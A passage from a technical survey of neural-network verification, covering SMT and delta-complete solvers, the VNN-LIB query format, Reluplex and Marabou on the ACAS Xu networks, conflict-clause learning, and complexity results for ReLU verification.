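| -0.35 to 0.35 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 s |
| -0.55 to 0.55 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 s |
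| -0.575 to 0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 s |
| -0.6 to 0.6 | safe | 1 | 0.79 s |

Every position in the training data was between -0.35 and 0.35, yet for some joint angles the network's prediction exceeded 0.55 in magnitude. The hardest ranges to check were just below and just above the network's true limit, where only small boxes could separate a real violation from a spurious one. Smaller boxes make the encoding much larger. Urban and Miné report that making the approximation ten times as precise made the encoding a hundred times as large, and a follow-up study handled only 20 hidden neurons.

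Later work still uses refinement. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) applies it to sigmoid and tanh because several newer verifiers approximated these functions only once and could not proceed if the approximation was too loose.

A solver can also work with the curve itself. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) use an SMT solver that does this in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*. The solver keeps an interval of possible values for each variable and repeatedly removes parts that can't contain a solution. Suppose z lies between -1 and 3, and y = sigmoid(z) lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The sigmoid reaches 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.9 at about z = 2.2, so the solver can shrink the interval for z to 0 to 2.2. It rounds the ends outwards so that rounding can't remove a solution. When it can't shrink the intervals further, it splits one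 in two and searches each part.

They compared three encodings of the sigmoid for this solver: an exponential formula, a built-in operation, and boxes of width 0.5. The boxes, which were meant to make the problem easier, were clearly the slowest. The built-in operation was at least as fast as the exponential formula on every benchmark.

A solver that works with the curve itself may not give a definite answer. Grundt and colleagues note that the theory their solver handles is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every formula in it. Their solver often returns a "candidate solution", a set of small intervals that might contain a solution.

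**Delta-complete solvers**, such as dReal, make this kind of answer precise. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two verdicts:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that the formula has a solution after every constraint is loosened by δ. For example, yB ≥ yA becomes yB ≥ yA - δ.

An "unsatisfiable" verdict proves stability, but a "δ-satisfiable" verdict may be spurious. In the example network at r = 1.249, class B's score never exceeds 2.498, so the network is stable. With δ = 0.01, however, the input (1.249, 0) satisfies the loosened constraint, because 2.498 is more than 2.49. The solver can therefore report "δ-satisfiable" even though no counterexample exists. It also loosens the equalities, so small errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

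If running the network shows that the reported input is not a real counterexample, the user can try a smaller δ. For a stable network with continuous activation functions on a closed box, reducing δ eventually gives a proof in principle, because class c's smallest lead over the box is positive and a small enough δ can't eliminate it. If the smallest lead is exactly zero, the network fails the property because of a tie, but the solver may return "δ-satisfiable" for every δ without ever finding the input where the tie occurs. A delta-complete solver is therefore not complete in the sense used for ReLU verifiers.

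### ONNX and VNN-LIB

Few people write these formulas by hand. A verifier usually reads the network from one file and the property from another, then builds its own encoding.

The network file is normally in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format that many machine-learning tools can write. ONNX represents a network as a graph of standard operations, such as matrix multiplication and ReLU, together with the weights. The property file is normally in VNN-LIB, the format that the annual competition uses. A query for the example network at r = 1 looks like this in version 2.0, after an opening line with the version number:

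```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

Here X[0] and X[1] are x1 and x2, Y[0] is the score of class A, and Y[1] is the score of class B. Operators come before the values they apply to, as in SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers. The query is satisfiable if some input meets all the assertions, so the last line has to describe the failure. If it described the desired result instead, with A's score above B's, almost any input would satisfy the query, and a reader might mistake "satisfiable" for a refutation of stability.

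The query contains no weights or hidden neurons, whereas an SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the query is deliberately kept separate from the model so that verifiers can check the same model file that people deploy. General SMT solvers can't read that file directly, but the verification platform CAISAR can translate ONNX models into SMT-LIB for them, according to the release notes in OCaml's *package caisar*.

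Daggitt (2025) announced VNN-LIB 2.0 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, along with software libraries for reading it. The first version had no formal grammar, and different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, so to check global robustness people had to merge two copies of the network into a new ONNX file and verify that instead of the file in use. In version 2.0, a query can declare the network twice and mark the second copy as equal to the first. The verifier can then reuse one copy's bounds for the other.

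Version 2.0 also makes the choice of arithmetic explicit. A query can declare its variables as a floating-point type, such as 32-bit, or as "real", as above. According to Roy and colleagues, a user who chooses "real" explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding, at the risk that the verdict does not hold for the deployed program. Requiring floating-point types everywhere would have excluded many existing verifiers.

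The exact meaning of a query still depends on the model file. ONNX has an official specification, but Roy and colleagues note that the format has no formal semantics, or mathematical definition of what each model computes. A working group began writing one for part of ONNX in 2024 but had not announced a release date by 2026. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore lists what such a definition must supply, including the number types, the function a model computes and the meaning of each comparison. Its own rules build on that list, so a new version of ONNX doesn't require a new version of VNN-LIB.

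## How SMT solvers decide the formula

The formula for a network combines an "or" for each ReLU neuron with linear equations and inequalities. Most SMT solvers use separate programs for these two kinds of constraint. A SAT engine picks a phase for each neuron without doing any arithmetic, and a linear-arithmetic solver checks whether any input fits the phases picked so far. This arrangement is called DPLL(T), after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who devised the underlying search in the early 1960s. The T stands for "theory", which here is linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

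### Guessing phases and learning from conflicts

Take the formula for the example network at r = 1. Let p1 mean that the first neuron is active and p2 that the second is. A run of DPLL(T) can go like this:

1. The SAT engine guesses that p1 is true. The arithmetic solver adds z1 ≥ 0 and a1 = z1 to the lines that always apply, and finds a solution such as x1 = x2 = 0 with a2 = 2.5. The real network never does this, but nothing yet ties a2 to z2.
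2. The engine guesses that p2 is true, which adds z2 ≥ 0 and a2 = z2. Class B's score is now z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2, while the formula needs at least 2.5. The arithmetic solver reports a conflict and the constraints that caused it. Apart from lines that always apply, these are a1 = z1 and a2 = z2, so p1 and p2 can't both be true. The engine adds the clause "not p1 or not p2" to the formula.
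3. The engine backtracks to the point where only p1 was true. The new clause now forces p2 to be false, with no guess needed (a step called unit propagation). Class B's score becomes x1 + x2, again at most 2, and the engine learns "not p1 or p2".
4. Those two clauses together rule out p1, so the engine makes it false and a1 becomes 0. It guesses p2 true, the score is x1 - x2, which is at most 2, and it learns "p1 or not p2".
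5. With p2 false as well, the score is 0, and the engine learns "p1 or p2".

No choice of p1 and p2 satisfies all four clauses, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the network is stable at r = 1. If the arithmetic solver had found a solution with both phases fixed, its values of x1 and x2 would have been a counterexample.

Clause learning did not help here because each clause involves both neurons and so excludes only the combination that produced it. The solver still tried all four combinations, as plain enumeration would. Albarghouthi nevertheless calls clause learning a key idea in modern SAT and SMT solvers, because a short clause can remove a large part of the search. In a network with 300 ReLU neurons, a clause involving three of them excludes an eighth of all 2^300 combinations.

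The clauses were long because the arithmetic solver has no constraints on a neuron's output until the engine sets that neuron's phase. After the first guess, a2 could still take any value. In a deep network, the outputs of the last hidden layer are likewise unconstrained until the engine sets phases there, so conflicts tend to appear late and involve many neurons.

### How far general-purpose solvers got

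After their 2010 study of the robot arm, Pulina and Tacchella tested the leading SMT solvers on formulas of this kind. *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (Tacchella, 2011) reports that the formulas were hard for the solvers of the time, which limited what anyone could verify in practice. A further comparison followed in 2012. According to Katz and colleagues, this work reached networks with a single hidden layer and at most 20 hidden neurons, and Leofante and colleagues also stress that the networks were shallow. The networks used sigmoid-like activation functions, which need more cases per neuron than a ReLU does, so the results don't transfer directly to ReLU networks.

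Katz and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2017. They took two of the 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks and eight simple queries asking whether a certain output could reach a certain value. Each solver had four hours:

| Solver | Type | Queries solved | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 | |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 | |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSat | SMT | 2 | 34 min and 163 min |
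| Gurobi | mixed-integer | 3 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | SMT with built-in ReLU | 8 | 2 s to 93 s |

They attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to the lack of direct support for ReLU and to the use of exact fractions, which is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. Gurobi's logs showed that it answered quickly when it did not need to split into cases and ran out of time whenever it did.

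The comparison probably overstates Reluplex's advantage a little. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the test measured how fast each solver finds an input, not how fast it proves that none exists. The Gurobi encoding also used one very large constant M for every neuron, which is the loosest form of the mixed-integer encoding, and tighter bounds might have helped Gurobi. Later evidence does support the result for the SMT solvers. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, tried cvc5, the successor to CVC4, on queries about the same collision-avoidance system, and it solved none within two hours.

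### The simplex method

Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex") extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, so that the arithmetic solver handles ReLUs directly. The solver can then often decide the formula without fixing a phase for every neuron.

Simplex gives every variable a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. It also keeps a list of equations, the tableau, in which each "basic" variable equals a weighted sum of the "non-basic" ones. The current values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds, and Simplex corrects these one at a time.

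If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the solver does an update, which moves the variable back within its bounds and adjusts every basic variable that depends on it. A basic variable can't be moved directly, so if one is out of bounds, the solver first does a pivot. It picks a non-basic variable from the same equation that has room to move in the direction that would bring the basic variable back towards its bounds, swaps the roles of the two and rewrites the tableau to match. The out-of-bounds variable is now non-basic, and an update can repair it. If no non-basic variable in the equation has room to move in the direction needed, no solution exists. If every variable is within its bounds, the current values are a solution.

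In step 2 above, with both neurons active, pivoting produces the row yB = 2·x1. The only other variable in the row, x1, is already at its upper bound of 1, so yB cannot rise above 2. This conflicts with the requirement that yB be at least 2.5. The row also shows which constraints cause the conflict.

### Letting ReLUs be wrong for a while

Reluplex keeps two variables for each neuron, the sum z and the output a, and lets them disagree during the search just as simplex lets variables break their bounds. Katz and colleagues add these rules to simplex:

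- **Repair the sum.** If a isn't ReLU(z), z is non-basic and a is at least 0, set z equal to a.
- **Repair the output.** If a isn't ReLU(z) and a is non-basic, set a to max(0, z).
- **Pivot for a repair.** If the variable to be changed is basic, pivot it first.
- **Split.** If z can still be both negative and positive, create two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.

The search succeeds when every variable is within its bounds and every a equals ReLU(z).

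Repairing a ReLU can push other variables out of bounds, and bringing those back can break another ReLU. Katz and colleagues always fix the bounds first and the ReLUs afterwards. To stop the repairs from repeating forever, they count the repairs and pivots for each neuron and split on it once the count reaches five, a threshold they chose by experiment. The search is guaranteed to end because a neuron needs at most one split on any branch, and once every neuron has a fixed phase, only an ordinary simplex problem remains. The same argument shows that the method is complete.

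Their own small example shows the repairs at work. The network has one input x and two hidden neurons with the sums z1 = x and z2 = -x, and its output is y = a1 + a2. The query asks whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. (They describe the network as returning its input unchanged. With these equations it returns |x|, which is the same thing for the inputs in the query.)

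To set up the tableau, the solver turns each equation into a new variable that has to equal zero:

s1 = z1 - x, s2 = z2 + x, s3 = y - a1 - a2.

The basic variables at the start are s1, s2 and s3, and all values are 0.

| Step | x | z1 | a1 | z2 | a2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Set y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s3 is 0.5 |
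| Pivot s3 with a1, set s3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a1 is not ReLU(z1) |
| Repair the sum: set z1 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s1 is 0.5 |
| Pivot s1 with x, set s1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s2 is 0.5 |
| Pivot s2 with z2, set s2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The solver has found the input x = 0.5 without guessing the phase of any ReLU. In the third row, the pivot rewrites s3 = y - a1 - a2 as a1 = y - a2 - s3. Lowering s3 from 0.5 to 0 then raises a1 to 0.5, which violates the first ReLU constraint, and the next step repairs it.

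### Getting by with fewer splits

Repairs help most when a solution exists. To prove that none exists, Reluplex has to rule out every branch, and it relies on tightening bounds to do so. It can use any row of the tableau to tighten the bounds of that row's basic variable. To compute the new lower bound, it multiplies each positive coefficient by its variable's lower bound and each negative coefficient by its variable's upper bound, then adds the products. For the new upper bound, it swaps the lower and upper bounds in this calculation.

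In the example network at r = 1, this is enough to prove stability without any splits, whereas the earlier run of DPLL(T) went through four cases. The sum z2 is at most 2, so a2 is at most 2. The formula requires yB ≥ 2.5, and a1 = yB - a2, so a1 is at least 0.5. The first neuron's output is therefore positive, which means the neuron is active, and the same reasoning shows that the second is active too. With both phases fixed, yB = 2·x1, which is at most 2 and so contradicts yB ≥ 2.5.

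Tightening takes time, and ordinary simplex programs use it sparingly. Katz and colleagues tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and those of the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. The extra work was worthwhile on the collision-avoidance networks, where splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons often fixed the phases of all the others.

When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current branch has no solution. Reluplex can then sometimes undo several splits at once, which is a basic form of conflict analysis. For example, if the search is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the fifth, Reluplex discards the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

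They also tried a shortcut for neurons that are almost decided. If the lower bound of z is a tiny negative number, the solver may raise it to 0 and treat the neuron as active. Any counterexample it then finds also holds for the original problem, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

A large network can take millions of pivots, so Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Every 5,000 pivots, it measures how far its values have drifted from the original equations and rebuilds the tableau if the error exceeds one millionth. Most of the experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. Katz and colleagues say that these measures raise confidence in the answers but don't guarantee soundness.

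### The ACAS Xu experiment

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The version under development in 2017 looked up its advice in a table that needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a problem for certified avionics hardware. Researchers had trained 45 neural networks as an experimental replacement, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

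Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six hidden layers contain 300 ReLU neurons in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score. Engineers had certified earlier systems partly by simulating 1.5 million encounters, but simulation can't rule out a wrong answer for an encounter that falls between the simulated ones.

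Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| | Situation | Required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder distant and much slower | score for "clear of conflict" stays under a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 h |
| 2 | same as 1 | "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 h |
| 3 | intruder ahead and approaching | never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 h |
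| 4 | intruder ahead, moving away more slowly | never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 h |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 h |
| 6 | intruder sufficiently far away | "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 h |
| 7 | large vertical separation | never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | |
| 8 | large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 h |
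| 9 | intruder near, last advisory "weak right" | "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 h |
| 10 | intruder far away | "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 h |

Reluplex therefore settled 166 of 171 queries. The time for property 1 covers only the 41 proofs, which took 2.7 hours each on average and about 1.5 million splits in total. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 are effectively stability properties because they require the same answer throughout a region, though engineers chose the region and the answer instead of taking both from a known input.

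The developers accepted the behaviour that violated property 2 because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The regions vary widely in size, which makes the number of proofs hard to interpret. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a narrow range of directions. Property 7, which Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove, covers every direction and heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet.

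Search depth is a better sign that the method worked as intended. For each property, the depth of the deepest chain of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested, never exceeded 69, far below the 300 that a solver might need if it had to guess every phase.

They also tested stability in a box around five arbitrarily chosen inputs to one of the networks, at five radii. Here are three of the five, with times in seconds:

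| Radius | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | refuted, 135 | proved, 863 | proved, 14,560 |
| 0.075 | refuted, 239 | proved, 436 | proved, 4,344 |
| 0.05 | refuted, 24 | proved, 99 | proved, 1,331 |
| 0.025 | proved, 609 | proved, 53 | proved, 221 |
| 0.01 | proved, 57 | proved, 1 | proved, 6 |

Making the box around point 5 ten times as wide made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. A wider box leaves more neurons undecided, so the solver has more to split on. Proof time also varies between inputs. At radius 0.1, the proof took four hours for point 5 and 14 minutes for point 3. The solver could verify global robustness only on small networks.

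These results were striking in 2017 because the networks were more than ten times the size of any that earlier methods had handled, but the solving times are long by present standards. In the tests by Isac and colleagues, the verifier NeuralSAT averaged a little over a minute per proof on these networks.

### Planet

Ehlers published a different remedy the same year, a verifier called Planet. Reluplex puts off guessing phases, whereas Planet keeps the SAT engine's guesses but adds a linear approximation of the whole network to the formula from the start. This lets the arithmetic solver constrain a neuron's output before its phase is known.

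If a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output must satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·(z - l)/(u - l).

On a graph of a against z, these three inequalities enclose a triangle with the ReLU curve along its lower two sides. This triangle is a relaxation of the neuron.

In the example network at r = 1, both sums lie between -2 and 2, so each output is at most (z + 2)/2. Class B's score is then at most (z1 + z2 + 4)/2 = x1 + 2, which can be as large as 3. This exceeds 2.5, so the relaxation doesn't settle the query by itself. But if the first neuron is inactive, the score is just a2, which is at most 2, and the arithmetic solver finds a conflict immediately. The first neuron must therefore be active, whatever the second one does. In the earlier DPLL(T) run, the corresponding guess led to no conflict until the engine had also picked a phase for the second neuron.

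Planet infers phases like this from the ones it has already picked, much as unit propagation does in a SAT solver, and derives extra conflict clauses from the results of its checks. The drawback is that it has to call a linear-programming solver repeatedly to find non-trivial clauses, as Isac and colleagues point out.

Huang and colleagues note that Planet's logical formula also handles max-pooling, which Reluplex left for future work. Ehlers tested Planet on recognizing handwritten digits and on a collision-avoidance problem other than ACAS Xu.

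### Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, was first released in 2019. Its developers extended the method to other piecewise-linear functions, such as maximum and absolute value, and computed bounds from the network's layers as well as from the tableau. They described a rebuilt version, Marabou 2.0, in 2024. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* lists its main parts as abstract interpretation, which computes output ranges layer by layer, a specialized convex optimization procedure, and a scheme for running in parallel. By then Marabou also accepted activation functions that aren't piecewise linear.

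Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time. Each repair may break other ReLUs, and Reluplex has no measure of whether the values as a whole are getting closer to a solution. The sum-of-infeasibilities search, which Haoze Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces these repairs with an optimization procedure that adds up the errors of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero.

The search starts from a relaxation like Planet's, which guarantees a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z for a neuron with input z and output a. The neuron's error is the smaller of a and a - z, which is zero exactly when a = ReLU(z). This minimum isn't linear, so the search picks a tentative phase for each neuron and counts the error as a - z if the phase is active and a if it is inactive. A linear program can then minimize the total error. If the minimum is zero, the solution obeys every ReLU and is a real counterexample. Otherwise,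 the search changes the tentative phase of some neuron and minimizes again. It keeps changes that lower the total, and occasionally one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck in a local minimum. After too many rejected changes, it splits on a neuron.

For the example network, the smallest possible totals are:

| Tentative phases | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| both inactive | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| first active, second inactive | 0.5 | 0 |
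| first inactive, second active | 0.5 | 0 |
| both active | 0.5 | 0 |

At r = 1.3, a search that starts with both neurons inactive finds a counterexample after one change. If it makes the first neuron active, the linear program returns the input (1.3, 1.3), where class B scores 2.6. At r = 1 the total never reaches zero, because no counterexample exists. The search is mainly a faster way to find counterexamples. In a large network it can try only a few of the possible phase patterns, so a positive total doesn't prove that there are no counterexamples, and Marabou still has to split until the bounds rule out every branch.

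Marabou's parallel scheme, split-and-conquer, divides a hard query into many easier ones and queues them for several processor cores to solve.

Proofs depend more on the quality of the bounds. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) improve Marabou's bounds with linear constraints that cover several neurons at once. In the example network at r = 1, the two separate triangles allow class B a score of 3. The joint constraint a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1 is also valid and limits the score to 2, which proves stability without a split. Finding such constraints for every neuron takes too long in a real network, so they do it only for a few, chosen by the rules that verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split on next. The same rules work because neurons with loose bounds are good choices for both purposes. On stability queries for networks that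 recognize handwritten digits, this addition let Marabou solve 49 per cent more queries and cut its running time by 17 per cent.

### Learning better clauses

In 2017, Katz and colleagues named better conflict analysis as a way to reduce splitting. When a branch ends in a conflict, the solver can learn a clause that rules out the combination of phases that led to it. The clause is useful in the same run only if it omits the phases that had nothing to do with the conflict. If the search picked 40 phases before the conflict and the clause includes all of them, it excludes only the branch that the search is already leaving.

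Marabou can produce a proof when it finds a query unsatisfiable, and the proof shows which facts the conflict depends on. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to remove derived bounds that a proof doesn't need. Its main purpose is to make proofs smaller for an independent checker, but it also proposes deriving clauses from the minimized proofs. According to the paper, no known verifier did this at the time.

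The verifier PICID builds conflict clauses from Marabou's proofs. Isac and colleagues connected Marabou, as the arithmetic solver, to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, in the DPLL(T) arrangement. When Marabou finds a conflict, its proof is a weighted sum of the equations that can't equal zero within the current bounds. PICID goes through each bound used in that sum. If the bound comes from a guessed phase, PICID adds that phase to the clause. If it was derived from other bounds, PICID traces those back in the same way until only guesses and the original constraints remain.

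They illustrate the method with a toy network that has three inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons with the sums z1 = x1 - x2 and z2 = 2·x2 + x3, and the output a2 - a1. The query asks whether the output can be -2 or less. Suppose the solver guesses that the first neuron is active, so that a1 = x1 - x2. The second output is never less than its sum, whichever phase it is in, so the network's output is at least

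2·x2 + x3 - (x1 - x2) = 3·x2 + x3 - x1 ≥ -1.

This contradicts -2, and the only guess involved is the first neuron's phase, so PICID learns that the first neuron is inactive. With a1 = 0, the output can't be negative, so the query is unsatisfiable. The solver needed two cases instead of four. Before guessing, it had also derived that the second neuron is always active, but PICID leaves this out of the proof because no conflict used it.

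The table compares PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format, on three sets of competition queries. Each cell gives the number proved and the number refuted:

| Queries | ReLU neurons | Marabou | PICID | PICID on 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 300 | 82 and 40 | 95 and 42 | 110 and 45 |
| SafeNLP, text classification (1,080) | 128 | 202 and 578 | 246 and 620 | 263 and 632 |
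| Handwritten digits (540) | 512 to 1,024 | 165 and 36 | 209 and 25 | 215 and 54 |

Across all four sets in the study, PICID completed proofs on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou. Its refutations ranged from 2.9 times as fast to a third slower, and without the extra cores it found fewer counterexamples for the handwritten digits. This fits how clauses work, since they rule out regions that contain no solution but don't show which region contains one. The clauses may not account for the whole gain, because PICID also changed the rule for choosing which neuron to split on next. NeuralSAT, which also learns clauses but has stronger bounding methods, settled all 180 ACAS Xu queries.

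Long clauses can still be useful in a later query. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that people rarely give a verifier just one query. A binary search for the largest stable radius takes ten or more queries on the same network and input, and verifiers normally start each one from scratch.

A clause learned at one radius remains valid at every smaller radius, because the larger box contains every input in the smaller one. It may be false at a larger radius. In the earlier search on the example network, which tested the radii 1, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, the query at 1.125 can reuse clauses from 1.5 and 1.25 but not from 1. One reusable clause is that the two neurons are never both inactive in a counterexample. A SAT solver checks each new branch against the inherited clauses. It rejects a branch that violates a clause,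 and if a clause leaves only one possible phase for a neuron, it fixes that phase.

Elsaleh and colleagues added clause reuse to Marabou and searched for the largest stable radius, to within 0.001, around each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Reusing clauses cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images finished within the time limit from 160 to 185. The other 815 images had no answer, so reuse helped noticeably but didn't change which networks are practical to verify. An average search recorded 107 clauses, and the inherited ones rejected a branch or fixed a phase only about eight times.

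The same idea did better on a problem with four inputs, the verification of Lyapunov functions for a spacecraft docking controller. Whenever a query timed out, the program split its domain in half and tried each half. Each half lies inside the original domain, so every clause still holds there. Reusing the clauses reduced the average time over 491 queries from 84 to 44 seconds, and the program settled all 491, compared with 489 without reuse.

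## Why the cost grows with depth and input size

Reluplex settled some collision-avoidance queries in seconds and timed out on others. The NP-completeness of neural-network verification, which papers usually cite to explain such failures, is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify. The cost on trained networks also depends on how many phase patterns (combinations of active and inactive ReLUs) the network allows and how many of them the verifier has to examine.

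### A logic puzzle inside a network

The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula such as

(p or q or s) and (not p or not q or s)

can be true. Each bracket is a clause with three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Nobody has found a method that solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length.

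A small ReLU network can represent the formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not p" becomes 1 - p. The value of a clause is then

1 - ReLU(1 - sum of its literals).

If all three literals are 0, the clause has value 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause has value 1.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, which would spoil the translation. With every variable at 0.5, the literals of every clause add up to 1.5 and every clause counts as true, even if the formula has no solution. To rule this out, give each variable x the penalty

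x - ReLU(2x - 1).

The penalty equals x when x is at most 0.5, and 1 - x when x is larger. It is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

To turn these parts into a stability question, let class B's score be the sum of the clause values minus the sum of the penalties, and let class A's score always be the number of clauses, here 2. The domain is the box of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). At the centre, class B scores 2 - 1.5 = 0.5, so the network's output is A. Class B can tie with A only where every penalty is zero and every clause is true, for example at p = 0, q = 0, s = 1. The network is therefore unstable exactly when the formula has a solution. The translation needs only one hidden layer, with one neuron per clause and two per variable, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

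### What the complexity results cover

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether any input meets given linear conditions on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete.

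The result is correct, but *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identifies gaps in both halves of the proof. To keep inputs near 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues had required ReLU(ε - x) + ReLU(x - 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a tiny ε. Both terms are zero at x = 0.5, so the condition allows a value it was meant to exclude. The penalty above is Sälzer and Lange's corrected version with its sign reversed.

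The other gap was that Katz and colleagues used the satisfying input itself as the certificate without showing that one of reasonable length exists. Sälzer and Lange use the ReLU phases instead, because a linear program can settle the question once they are fixed. The problem therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the ReLUs make the problem hard.

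The certificate works only for refutations. Deciding whether a network has no counterexample is a problem in co-NP, and no known type of short certificate works for every claim that none exists.

Sälzer and Lange also found that the problem is mostly no easier for simpler networks. It stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

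Verification can therefore be hard in the worst case even for shallow networks, and depth can also make it hard for narrow ones. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four inputs and four neurons per layer. The proof starts with a narrow network that simulates a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) when its output repeatedly becomes its next input. It then chains copies of this network into one feed-forward network, whose width stays at four while the number of layers grows with the number of steps simulated.

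With sigmoid-like activations, the first question is whether any algorithm can always give an exact answer. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) connects this question to one posed by the logician Alfred Tarski, who asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses arithmetic and the exponential function. Tarski's problem is still open, but such an algorithm could also verify sigmoid networks exactly. The paper also cites a proof that verification within an error tolerance is NP-complete for any activation function with a finite Lipschitz constant.

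Verification is harder for two other kinds of network. According to the same paper, it is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks, which store numbers in a few bits, when the specification refers to those bits. PSPACE contains every problem in NP and probably many more. For some networks that take graphs as input, verification is undecidable.

### Counting phase patterns and regions

A network with 300 undecided neurons has up to 2^300 phase patterns, about 2 × 10^90. Plain enumeration is impractical even with far fewer undecided neurons. At a thousand linear programs per second, enumerating the patterns takes 17 minutes for 20 undecided neurons, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40.

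Many of those patterns can't occur, however. Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the input space along the line, plane or higher-dimensional hyperplane where its sum is zero. Two lines cut a plane into at most four regions, as in the example network. Three lines cut it into at most seven, although three neurons have eight phase patterns. In general, n hyperplanes cut a space with d dimensions into at most

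C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 50 neurons and five inputs, this gives

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936.

That is far smaller than 2^50, which is about 10^15. With 50 or more inputs, the sum counts every subset of the 50 neurons and equals 2^50.

Each further layer multiplies the bound. Within one region of the first layer, the second layer's sums are linear in the original inputs, so 50 more hyperplanes can cut that region into at most 2,369,936 pieces.

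| Inputs | Regions from one layer of 50 neurons, at most | Regions from six such layers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 | 4 × 10^18 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 2 × 10^38 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^60 |
| 25 | 6.3 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^88 |
| 50 or more | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^90 |

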